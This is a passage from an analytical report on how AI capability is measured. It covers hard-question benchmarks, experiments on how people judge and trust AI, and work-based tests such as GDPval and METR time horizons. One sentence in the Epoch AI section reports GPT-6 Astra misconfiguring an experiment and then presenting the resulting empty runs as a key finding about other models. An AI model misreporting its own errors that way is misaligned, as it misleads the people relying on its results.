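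This helps to explain why the best models scored highly on prompts that the team had selected for causing errors. Someone who saw only the errors would have expected much lower scores. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that Google DeepMind is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find simple tasks that leading models still get wrong. Unless the organisers also record the tasks that models got right, the entries will show what kinds of error models make but not how often they make them.

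### Questions with a short answer

FrontierMath is a benchmark of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI built with professional mathematicians. Each problem's writer already has an answer, unlike in the collections of open problems that share the benchmark's name. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason and run code, and then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, often a whole number or a formula. A computer compares the returned answer with the official one, and the model's reasoning doesn't count towards the score.

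Although the answers were easy to compare, the official ones were hard to get right. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. This left 295 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4, the hardest group. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* that people can no longer reliably write questions that are hard enough for leading models and also provide correct answers to them. The 42% error rate in a benchmark that experts had vetted supports their concern, though the experts were able to correct most of the faulty problems.

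In December 2025, according to Marro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 40.7% on Tiers 1–3 and 31.3% on Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of its 41 private problems. The corrections explain at most part of this rise. GPT-5.2 Pro's Tier 4 score corresponds to about 15 problems. Even if it had also answered all 12 of the later-corrected problems correctly and been marked wrong, it would have had only 27 of the 41, or 66%.

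*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each with a definite final answer. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3 each. The exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 89% to almost 100%, so the model is clearly very good at calculations of this kind.

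Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first, but the mistakes turned out to be in the human solutions. This kind of correction can bias a score. If testers recheck only the answers that disagree with the official ones, the score can only go up, because they will find cases where the model was right and the official answer was wrong but miss cases where both were wrong in the same way.

### What short answers leave out

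As with open problems, someone else has already chosen the question. When it has a short, known answer, the model also doesn't have to judge whether the problem is solvable, decide whether to switch to a different one, run an experiment, or persuade other researchers that its result is correct. Humanity's Last Exam excludes open-ended questions, and its *Nature* paper acknowledges that a high score would not by itself show that a model could do research on its own.

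Benchmarks that mark only a short final answer don't test whether a model can prove it. A model can compute small cases, extrapolate from the pattern and submit the right number without proving that the pattern holds. FrontierMath's contributors tried to prevent this, but one of them, commenting on the essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* (2025), thought that the problems varied greatly in how easy their answers were to guess.

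OpenAI reported that its o3-mini model solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of code. But a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist wrote in an essay that they couldn't get the model to solve a single recent Olympiad problem, and that it was worse at school competition proofs than they had been in ninth grade. The medallist suggested that this was because problems with numerical answers tend to need careful calculation more than new ideas, which people who write such problems find surprisingly hard to avoid.

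The comparison was unfair because OpenAI had let the model think for much longer than ordinary users could. Models have also become far better at proofs since then. The format still seems to matter, though. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4 but only 2 of the 68 problems in FrontierMath Erdős, which had been unsolved and required full proofs.

### Why designers choose hard questions

Benchmark designers have good reason to leave out questions that every model can answer, because a question that all models pass, or all fail, doesn't help distinguish between them. Esposito and Zhang build this into their model of benchmarks, in which a question is most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best systems.

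A standard formula, which Marro and colleagues also use, shows how much a question's difficulty affects how well it separates two models. A model of strength b answers a question of difficulty d correctly with probability 1/(1 + e^−(b − d)). Take two models with strengths 1 and 0. On questions of difficulty 0.5, they succeed 62% and 38% of the time, so the stronger model gets on average 24 more right out of 100. On very easy questions, with difficulty −4, they succeed 99.3% and 98.2% of the time, a difference of only about one in 100. The gap is just as small on very hard questions, with difficulty 5. A tester with money for 100 questions would learn more about which of these models is stronger from questions of medium difficulty.

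Artificial Analysis (2026) chose questions for difficulty when it updated its Intelligence Index in October. The index combines several benchmarks into one score. The update replaced Humanity's Last Exam with a refined set of 1,000 questions from that exam, dropped questions that models had mastered from another test, and used a hard subset of a third. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on an earlier version of the index and 57 on the new one. The model was the same, so the lower score reflects a harder test. Artificial Analysis also launched a separate index to track ability over the years on one continuous scale. This is sensible because a test that its makers keep adjusting to separate the latest models can't also serve as a fixed measure of progress.

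A score on hard questions can mislead a reader who takes it as a measure of overall ability. Suppose leading models can already do 90% of the tasks in some field, and a designer builds a benchmark from the other 10%. A leading model that scores 20% on it can do 92% of the field's tasks. If its successor scores 40%, the headline will be that performance has doubled, while the share of tasks it can do has risen from 92% to 94%. The extra two points may be very valuable, since they could include the tasks that people most want help with. But a reader who saw only the benchmark scores could not tell that both models can do most of the field's tasks.

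The ranking may not carry over to other tasks either. The formula assumes that every question has one difficulty, the same for all models, and that each model has one strength. This assumption fails when capability is uneven across tasks (a "jagged frontier"). FrontierMath's Tier 4 and Humanity's Last Exam both consist of hard questions with short answers, but they rank GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in opposite orders. Astra led on Tier 4, by 97.6% to 87.8%, and trailed on the exam with tools, by 57.2% to 65.0%. The gap on Tier 4 is only four problems and could be luck, but the exam has thousands of questions, so Astra's lower score there probably reflects a real weakness on those questions.

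A designer who drops easy questions assumes that models that have passed them will keep passing them. Humanity's First Exam shows that this assumption isn't safe. A benchmark made only of hard questions would miss occasional failures on simple prompts, and two models with the same score on it could differ greatly in how often they make simple mistakes.

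## How people judge AI from the tasks they have seen

Before relying on an AI system, people see it handle a few tasks and guess how well it will handle others. Since 2023, researchers have run controlled experiments on how people make these guesses and what happens when they guess wrong.

### Consultants and a task that GPT-4 failed

In 2023 Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. About half the consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited the model, such as thinking up a new shoe and planning how to market it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks on average and worked 25.1% faster, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher.

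The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands deserved investment, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet was misleading unless the reader caught certain details in the interviews. About 84% of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 60% to 70% of those with GPT-4. On average, access to the model lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

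Dell'Acqua and colleagues had looked for a task that GPT-4 would get wrong and skilled people would get right, which is adversarial filtering with a single question. The result shows that good consultants using a model can make a mistake that most of them would have avoided alone. It doesn't show how much consulting work is like the brand task. If a consultant does 100 tasks in a month, the result is consistent with two of them being beyond the model's ability, or 40. The 18 other tasks were not a random sample either, so averaging the gains on them with the loss on the brand task wouldn't give the net effect on the firm.

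*Organization Science* published the study in March 2026, according to Harvard Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). The study's figures still describe GPT-4 in 2023, so they don't show what consultants would gain or lose with a current model.

### From one answer to the next

The consultants who made mistakes had trusted GPT-4 on a task where it was weak. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people form expectations about what a model can do well. They showed each participant a question and asked how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. Then they showed how a model had answered a different question and asked the participant to revise the estimate. The survey never named a model. It drew on 16,347 questions from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, including law, chemistry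 and logic puzzles.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, seeing the answer to one question usually didn't change people's estimates for the other. People learn little about arithmetic ability, for instance, from a correct answer about a television sitcom. Vafa and colleagues therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in each new stage of the survey. Choosing pairs this way made the survey efficient, but the 18,972 responses overstate how often people generalise from one question to another.

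The changes in people's estimates were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one pair that did not, BERT identified which was which 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also predicted that people would change their estimates more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% of the time against 32%).

Vafa and colleagues then compared the predicted beliefs with the real answers of eight models. Let b be a person's estimate that the model will get a question right, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The score for that question is

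yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

and the total is divided by the highest possible total, so that it runs from 0 to 1. The number α sets how much a wrong answer matters. With α = 1, a person should use the model whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. With α = 99, they should use it only above 99%.

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) and the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). The other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392 at 99%, and Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored highest. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

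One of their examples shows how this could happen. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. The second model would score higher on any fixed test of the three subjects. But a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all three, and if they ask about each equally often, a third of the answers will be wrong. The same user would give the first model only arithmetic and get no wrong answers.

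The data support the example less firmly than the conclusion suggests. At the 99% threshold, the best and worst models' scores differ by 0.013 on 500 sampled pairs of questions, which is weak evidence for a ranking. Almost all the weight at that threshold falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the scores imply that people would give each of the eight models, on average, a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering questions it then missed. People were about equally bad at predicting the failures of strong and weak models.

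The score also doesn't reflect how often a model is wrong. Suppose a strong model misses 10 questions in 100 and people trust 63% of its wrong answers, while a weak model misses 50 and people trust 61%. The strong model does slightly worse on this kind of measure, but people trust a wrong answer from it about 6 times in 100, compared with about 30 times for the weak model. A more capable model does more harm only if people give it enough extra tasks that it can't do, as in the calculus example.

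### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In the calculus example, the user assumes that what is easier for people is easier for the model. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this habit human projection. They tested the assumption on ChatGPT 3.5 with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test, measuring each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. The model solved 82% of the problems, while people averaged 67%. It missed about one in five at every level of difficulty, and how hard a problem was for people explained only 0.2% of the variation in whether the model solved it.

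Dreyfuss and Raux asked 911 people to each predict ChatGPT's success on ten of these problems, and another 222 to predict the success of a randomly chosen person. They paid for accurate predictions. For every additional 10 people in 100 who failed a problem, the predicted chance of success fell by about 6.6 percentage points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants gave ChatGPT roughly a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest.

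Their average prediction for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly its true rate. But they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones, so someone who checked only the overall average would have wrongly thought that people understood the model well.

The flatter slope for ChatGPT might mean that people only partly project human difficulty onto it. It might also be flatter because people believe machines are good at mathematics, which leaves less room for predictions to fall. Predictions by the participants most optimistic about other people had nearly the same slope as predictions about ChatGPT, so the second explanation probably accounts for some of the difference.

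In the next part of the experiment, participants predicted success on a hard problem, saw how ChatGPT had done on another problem, and predicted again. Seeing it solve a hard problem raised their estimates more than seeing it solve an easy one, by about 13 points according to the regression results. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered their estimates more than seeing it fail a hard one, but only by about 5 points. Raux said in MIT IDE's *New research highlights the psychology and policy of AI and algorithms* that people "overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes". Outside the laboratory, people encounter such results when they read that AI has solved a famous problem or see the strawberry screenshot.

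Misplaced beliefs can lead people to use AI too much. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 117 participants 60 tasks, one at a time, to pass either to a human or to an AI, and told them after each task whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard tasks, while the human succeeded 78% of the time on easy tasks and 23% on hard ones. The best policy was to give the easy tasks to the human and the hard ones to the AI. With equal numbers of each, this would give a success rate of 72%, compared with 66% for using the AI throughout.

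At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a chatbot-like typing effect, compared with 15% when Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI as a "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the difference is about 11 people. Dreyfuss and Raux also chose the success rates to make overuse as likely as possible, so the result doesn't show how common overuse is.

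Projection can also turn people against a useful system. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice and is right most of the time. The wrong answers were all equally useless, but some were more humanlike than others. For example, when a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install it is a more humanlike mistake than an answer about baby food. Of the parents who saw the more humanlike errors, 49% asked for a link to the chatbot instead of to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less humanlike ones.

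### Why the inference works for people

Judging people by the hardest thing they can do is usually sensible, because human abilities are strongly correlated. The reason can be seen in the formula that describes how benchmark questions separate two models, which comes from the theory of school testing.

Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0). A strong student solves a hard problem (difficulty 3) 27% of the time, and a weak one solves it 5% of the time. On an easy problem (difficulty −1), the strong student succeeds 95% of the time and the weak one 73%. If the student solves the hard problem, the chance that they are strong rises from 50% to 85%. Solving the easy problem would raise it only to 57%. Failing the hard problem would lower it to 43%, and failing the easy one would lower it to 15%.

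After the student solves the hard problem, the teacher's estimate of the student's chance of solving an untried easy problem also rises, from 84% to 92%. This inference assumes that success on both kinds of problem depends on a single ability, and that the problems have the same order of difficulty for everyone. In a mathematics class, these assumptions are close enough to the truth for exams to work.

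ChatGPT 3.5 failed equally often on school problems at every level, so solving a hard problem was no better evidence that it could solve the easy ones than solving any other problem. An observer also cannot infer that a model has easier skills from its proof of a famous theorem, unless tests on models have shown that the two abilities go together.

People seem to assume that an AI that is good at one task will be good at others. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that participants expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures, with different accuracy on each task. Participants whose estimate of the assistant's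 accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues seem too strict in treating this carry-over as a departure from rationality, on the grounds that a careful user would start afresh with each task. If a system checks grammar badly, its maker may have built the rest of it badly too, so a user with no other information might reasonably lower their expectations a little. The more worrying finding is that once people had evidence, they corrected their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as the standard rules of probability would require.

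### Newer experiments on easy mistakes

Two experiments from 2025 and 2026 examined how much more harshly people judge AI for failing at something easy, and their results differ. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. Missing someone lowered its rating by about 30 points, even if the person was barely visible. Missing someone whom a human would easily have seen lowered it by about 12 more. This fits what Dreyfuss and Raux found.

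In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected the same but did not find it. They showed 577 US adults an AI tool drawing ten diagrams from written descriptions. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the right to use it on new diagrams, where each success would earn them 50 cents.

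The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids were only about a cent lower when the errors were on easy diagrams, which could be chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference of two or three cents, about as much as two extra errors lowered bids. In a questionnaire, however, participants lowered their expectations of AI more after errors on easy diagrams.

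Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind strange failures if they can see the pattern. A tool that always fails on simple diagrams is odd but predictable, like a calculator that can't hold a conversation. Most chatbot users can't see a pattern so easily, because they see scattered successes and failures on unrelated tasks. The diagram study therefore limits the claim about projection but doesn't refute it.

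### Headlines and demonstrations

The ten diagrams also served as a demonstration, but participants adjusted their bids less than the results could have justified. A participant who took the results at face value would bid 45 cents after seeing nine successes in ten and 25 cents after seeing five. The actual bids differed by 6 cents instead of 20. Participants had to write their own instructions to the tool, so some may have doubted their own ability more than the AI's. Still, the weak response resembles the slow updating in the study by Biswas and colleagues. It suggests that a selective demonstration may mislead viewers less than its success rate would imply, but also that a representative one may do little to correct them.

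Experiments on media coverage have mostly tested how writers describe AI, not which achievements they report. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 815 people passages that either did or did not describe AI in human-like terms. The wording did not substantially change their views, but a text about the dangers of AI did. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), short videos that presented language models as companions led viewers to credit them with more developed mental capacities. The videos had less effect after people had used a model's answers to complete tasks.

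Neither experiment showed people a headline about a solved problem and asked what else the AI could do. The closest evidence is Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that an AI's success on a hard problem raised people's predictions for another hard problem by 13 points. They did not test how much such a success raises expectations for easy tasks, because people's estimates for those were already near 100%.

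### Whether experience corrects the errors

Users may not learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses even if they often see whether it was right. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematical model, a person who believes in a single scale of ability never settles on using AI for only one of two kinds of task, even when that is best. If the AI beats humans on hard tasks, the person concludes that it has more ability and must beat them on easy ones too. The study's participants did better than the model predicts. Even with the chatbot-like AI, 55% had found the best split by the end of the 60 tasks.

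To learn how good a model is, people also need to find out the right answers. In four experiments on repeated use, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that participants without this feedback did not significantly adjust their trust to how good the models were. A programmer whose code fails its tests gets feedback within minutes, but someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom may never find out whether the answer was right.

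Frequent use doesn't guarantee good judgement about when AI is worth using. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people turned to AI for simple tasks more often than people predict they would. It found no evidence that AI saved them time, and they reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone.

These experiments cannot show whether the errors persist over years of use. The 60 decisions in Dreyfuss and Raux's study took place in a single session. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on how people rely on AI, most studies used novices and many used simulated systems. Experts working in their own field may judge better, though the consultants' results show that professional skill alone is not enough. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey of users, calls for studies that follow people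 over time, through repeated use and software updates.

Updates make it harder to learn what AI can do, because what a user knows about one model may not hold for its replacement. A current model would have little trouble with the school problems that ChatGPT 3.5 missed in August 2023. A person who learned from experience that chatbots fail at one easy problem in five would now be too pessimistic, and would have to learn the new model's weaknesses from scratch.

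## Tests drawn from real work

Testers can give AI systems work that people are paid to do, instead of guessing from puzzles and exam questions. They still have to choose which work. Nobody has a list of every task people do in their jobs, so each test starts from something narrower, such as a database of occupations, the categories on a freelance website or one organisation's own projects. Scores on these tests have ranged from about 1% to over 80%.

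### GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval covers office work in large industries. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, they chose the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of $3 trillion a year.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, about 30 for each occupation. They matched the tasks to O*NET, a US government database of what each occupation involves, and at least three people reviewed every task. The tasks cover a much broader range of work than most benchmarks do, but they are not a random sample of what the professionals do, because the professionals chose which tasks to write up.

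GDPval leaves out physical work, as well as tasks that need personal data, proprietary software, a lot of unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. Each request contains all the background the model needs, whereas workers often have to find out what a client or manager wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues gave a model less background, it did worse. These exclusions probably make models look better than they would if tested on whole jobs.

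Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which was which. On the 220 tasks that OpenAI made public, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

These percentages don't measure how many tasks a model can do. If two equally good professionals competed and tied 20% of the time, each would win 40% of the comparisons and score 60%, because ties count toward the score. A model's work can also lose a comparison even though a client would happily use it, or win despite containing a serious mistake.

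### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which also built Humanity's Last Exam, took a different approach with the Remote Labor Index, building it mostly from whole projects that freelancers had already finished. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) began with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers, and ruled out 21. Some of those need physical work, such as local photography, and some take time to show results, such as improving a website's search ranking. Others, including back-end software development, are hard to assess on a web page.

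They advertised for past work in the other 43 categories and paid freelancers an average of $41 per project. After several rounds of filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including animation, architecture and data analysis. The filtering removed projects that involved dealing with people, which probably raised the models' scores. Leaving out back-end development probably lowered them, since coding is one of the models' strengths.

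The median project took 11.5 hours, and completion times matched those of a random sample of Upwork jobs. The projects are therefore realistic in length, but the mix of work may not be, because Mazeika and colleagues placed one advertisement per category regardless of demand. Freelancers also chose which past projects to sell, and few would offer a job that went badly, so an AI system has to match work that a professional was willing to show others.

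Graders pass the AI's work only if it is at least as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. When the test launched in October 2025, the best system passed six of 240 projects (2.5%). Mazeika and colleagues report that graders agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time, so the high agreement is limited evidence that the grading is reliable.

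Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the improvement may come from a better set-up. The newer models could use more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised their work before they submitted it. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

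Other testers choose not to cover the whole economy. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* that basing a benchmark on shares of GDP is a mistake, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields. They test 11 areas, including chip design, law and trading, and deliberately leave out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%. Their choice makes sense for an investor, but we can't infer from the score how well AI would handle an insurance claim.

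### Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its employees do regularly. The October 2026 round had six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Staff marked the results by hand against the requirements they would set for a colleague.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. These two newer models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. No model fully met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

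A model can meet most of the requirements and still fail every task. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each. It will meet all ten only 14% of the time. If its chance on each requirement rose to 97%, it would meet all ten 74% of the time. A 15-point rise in the average share of requirements met could therefore turn a model that rarely completes a task into one that usually does.

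The requirements also differ in difficulty. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that calls for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

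Hong and colleagues had also removed the task of making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the chart had stayed in as a twelfth task, full marks on it would have raised a model's average from 65% to only 68%. But Epoch AI might no longer have been able to report that no model met the standard on any task. If it keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, it could automate half of its work and still report the same result.

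Hong and colleagues disclosed the removal, so readers can allow for it. The bigger limitation is that the tasks are few and all come from one research organisation. They are good evidence about whether Epoch AI can hand over its work to AI, but much weaker evidence about whether a law firm or a hospital could.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in human working time. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation.

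METR first pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task. It then runs an AI agent on each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. With a horizon of two hours and b = 0.77, for example, a model would succeed on 80% of 20-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks.

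A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. A model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks instead of being 50% on each one. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

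The human times are uncertain, partly because METR leaves out failed attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that counting those attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47% but barely change their rate of growth.

In March 2025 the leading models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR had to find harder tasks to measure this. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its previous set took people eight hours or more, and it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable (METR, 2026).

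### What the 27 hours apply to

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and clearly specified, and those used to measure the time horizon have answers that a computer can check. These requirements exclude much of the work people do, as the need for a short answer does in other benchmarks. METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar rates but differed in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. A model with a 27-hour horizon on these software tasks might have a horizon of minutes on other work.

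METR's task times also come from people who are new to each task. An employee who already knows the code and the customer would often be faster, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire or an outside contractor.

In METR's original study, agents did worse on "messier" tasks, which are closer to ordinary work. The November update included some messy tasks that are hard to score automatically. Models were improving on such tasks, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations designed by the models to be useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but on coding and optimisation tasks they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

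Automatic checks can also be too lenient on software tasks. In August 2025, METR reported testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The model's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the projects to accept without changes. The problems included missing documentation and poor testing.

METR later looked at SWE-bench, a well-known benchmark that asks models to fix reported problems in open-source software. Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, rejected half of the changes that had passed the automatic tests, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). Their reasons included poor code quality and failure to follow the project's conventions. A rejected change isn't necessarily worthless, since a maintainer can often send it back for correction, but someone has to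 spend time on it, and a pass rate doesn't measure that time.

### Tasks that users choose

AI companies also have records of what people use their systems for. These cover far more tasks than any test, but users choose which tasks to give the system. Suppose a worker has 100 tasks, and an AI system could do 40 of them. The worker guesses fairly well which ones it can do, and gives it 30 of those 40, plus 10 of the other 60. The system succeeds 75% of the time, although it could do only 40% of the tasks. If the worker then stops giving it eight of the ten tasks it failed, the success rate rises to 94% without any change in the system.

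Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports that began in February 2025, is the best-known record of this kind. Anthropic uses an automated system to match conversations with Claude to tasks in O*NET, the database that OpenAI used for GDPval. In the first report, 37% of conversations were about computing and mathematical work, though only about 3% of US workers have jobs in that group. The index covers only tasks for which people found Claude worth using, so it can't show how well Claude would do at others.

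In January 2026 Anthropic added estimates of success. Claude judged from each transcript whether it had completed the task and estimated how long a person would have taken. In ordinary conversations, its success rate fell to 50% on tasks that would take a person about 19 hours. For requests that businesses sent through their own software, it fell to 50% at about 3.5 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of the time, was around two hours.

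Anthropic gave selection as one reason for the difference, since users bring tasks they expect Claude to manage. Another is that people in a conversation can split a long task into steps and correct mistakes along the way. Businesses' automated requests allow less of this, which may be why their figure is closer to METR's. Claude also marked its own work, so the 19 hours should not be treated as a rival estimate of the ability METR measures.

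Anthropic also took failures into account when it estimated how much AI could add to the annual growth of US labour productivity. Its estimate fell from 1.8 percentage points to 1.2 when it applied success rates from conversations, and to 1.0 when it applied those from businesses' requests. This is a sensible correction for tasks that Claude failed, but it doesn't account for tasks that people never tried, because the success rates come from tasks that users selected.

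Users can also make a system look worse than it is. Some do the easy parts of a job themselves and ask for help only when they are stuck. Others give a system harder work as it improves. Suppose that in June a team gives an AI 80 easy tasks and 20 hard ones, and it completes 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. By October it completes 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, but the team now gives it 50 of each. Its overall success rate falls to 70%, although it has improved at both.

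A similar shift is under way at OpenAI. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), a September report on how the company's researchers use coding agents, found that the agents were taking on more complex tasks and succeeding more often. In the report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

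Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) looked at where the agents' performance was still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. These results are compatible with the earlier report, because a system that can do some tasks lasting several days may still fail at many that last an afternoon.

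*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's trend, using the 80% horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds four times out of five. Naam estimates METR-style horizons from the models' benchmark scores. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon, which works out to about 12 minutes, and 41 times as long as Google's, which works out to about 9 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to a selection bias in benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks.

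The direction of the gap supports him. If OpenAI's researchers mostly give agents tasks they expect them to complete, their records should make the agents look more capable than they are, yet the horizon from those records is much shorter than the one from benchmarks. The size of the gap is less certain, because METR did not measure the benchmark horizon directly. Some tasks in the companies' records may also have been impossible for anyone to complete as requested, an objection Naam discusses.

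In one METR experiment, software developers submitted tasks from their work, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. In February 2026, METR reported that 30% to 50% of the developers had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI would probably have saved a lot of time on those tasks, so the experiment likely understated AI's benefit.

Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone spent up to eight hours making the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Neither the users nor the model influenced the choice of task, but METR still chose it, and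 one optimisation problem can't represent research as a whole.

### Why the results differ

Each of the four tests shows that models have improved or that the newest ones are ahead, but the results give very different impressions of how much work AI can do.

| Test | Tasks | What counts as success | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Written by professionals in 44 occupations | At least as good as a professional's work | 47.6% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 83.0% (GPT-5.4) |
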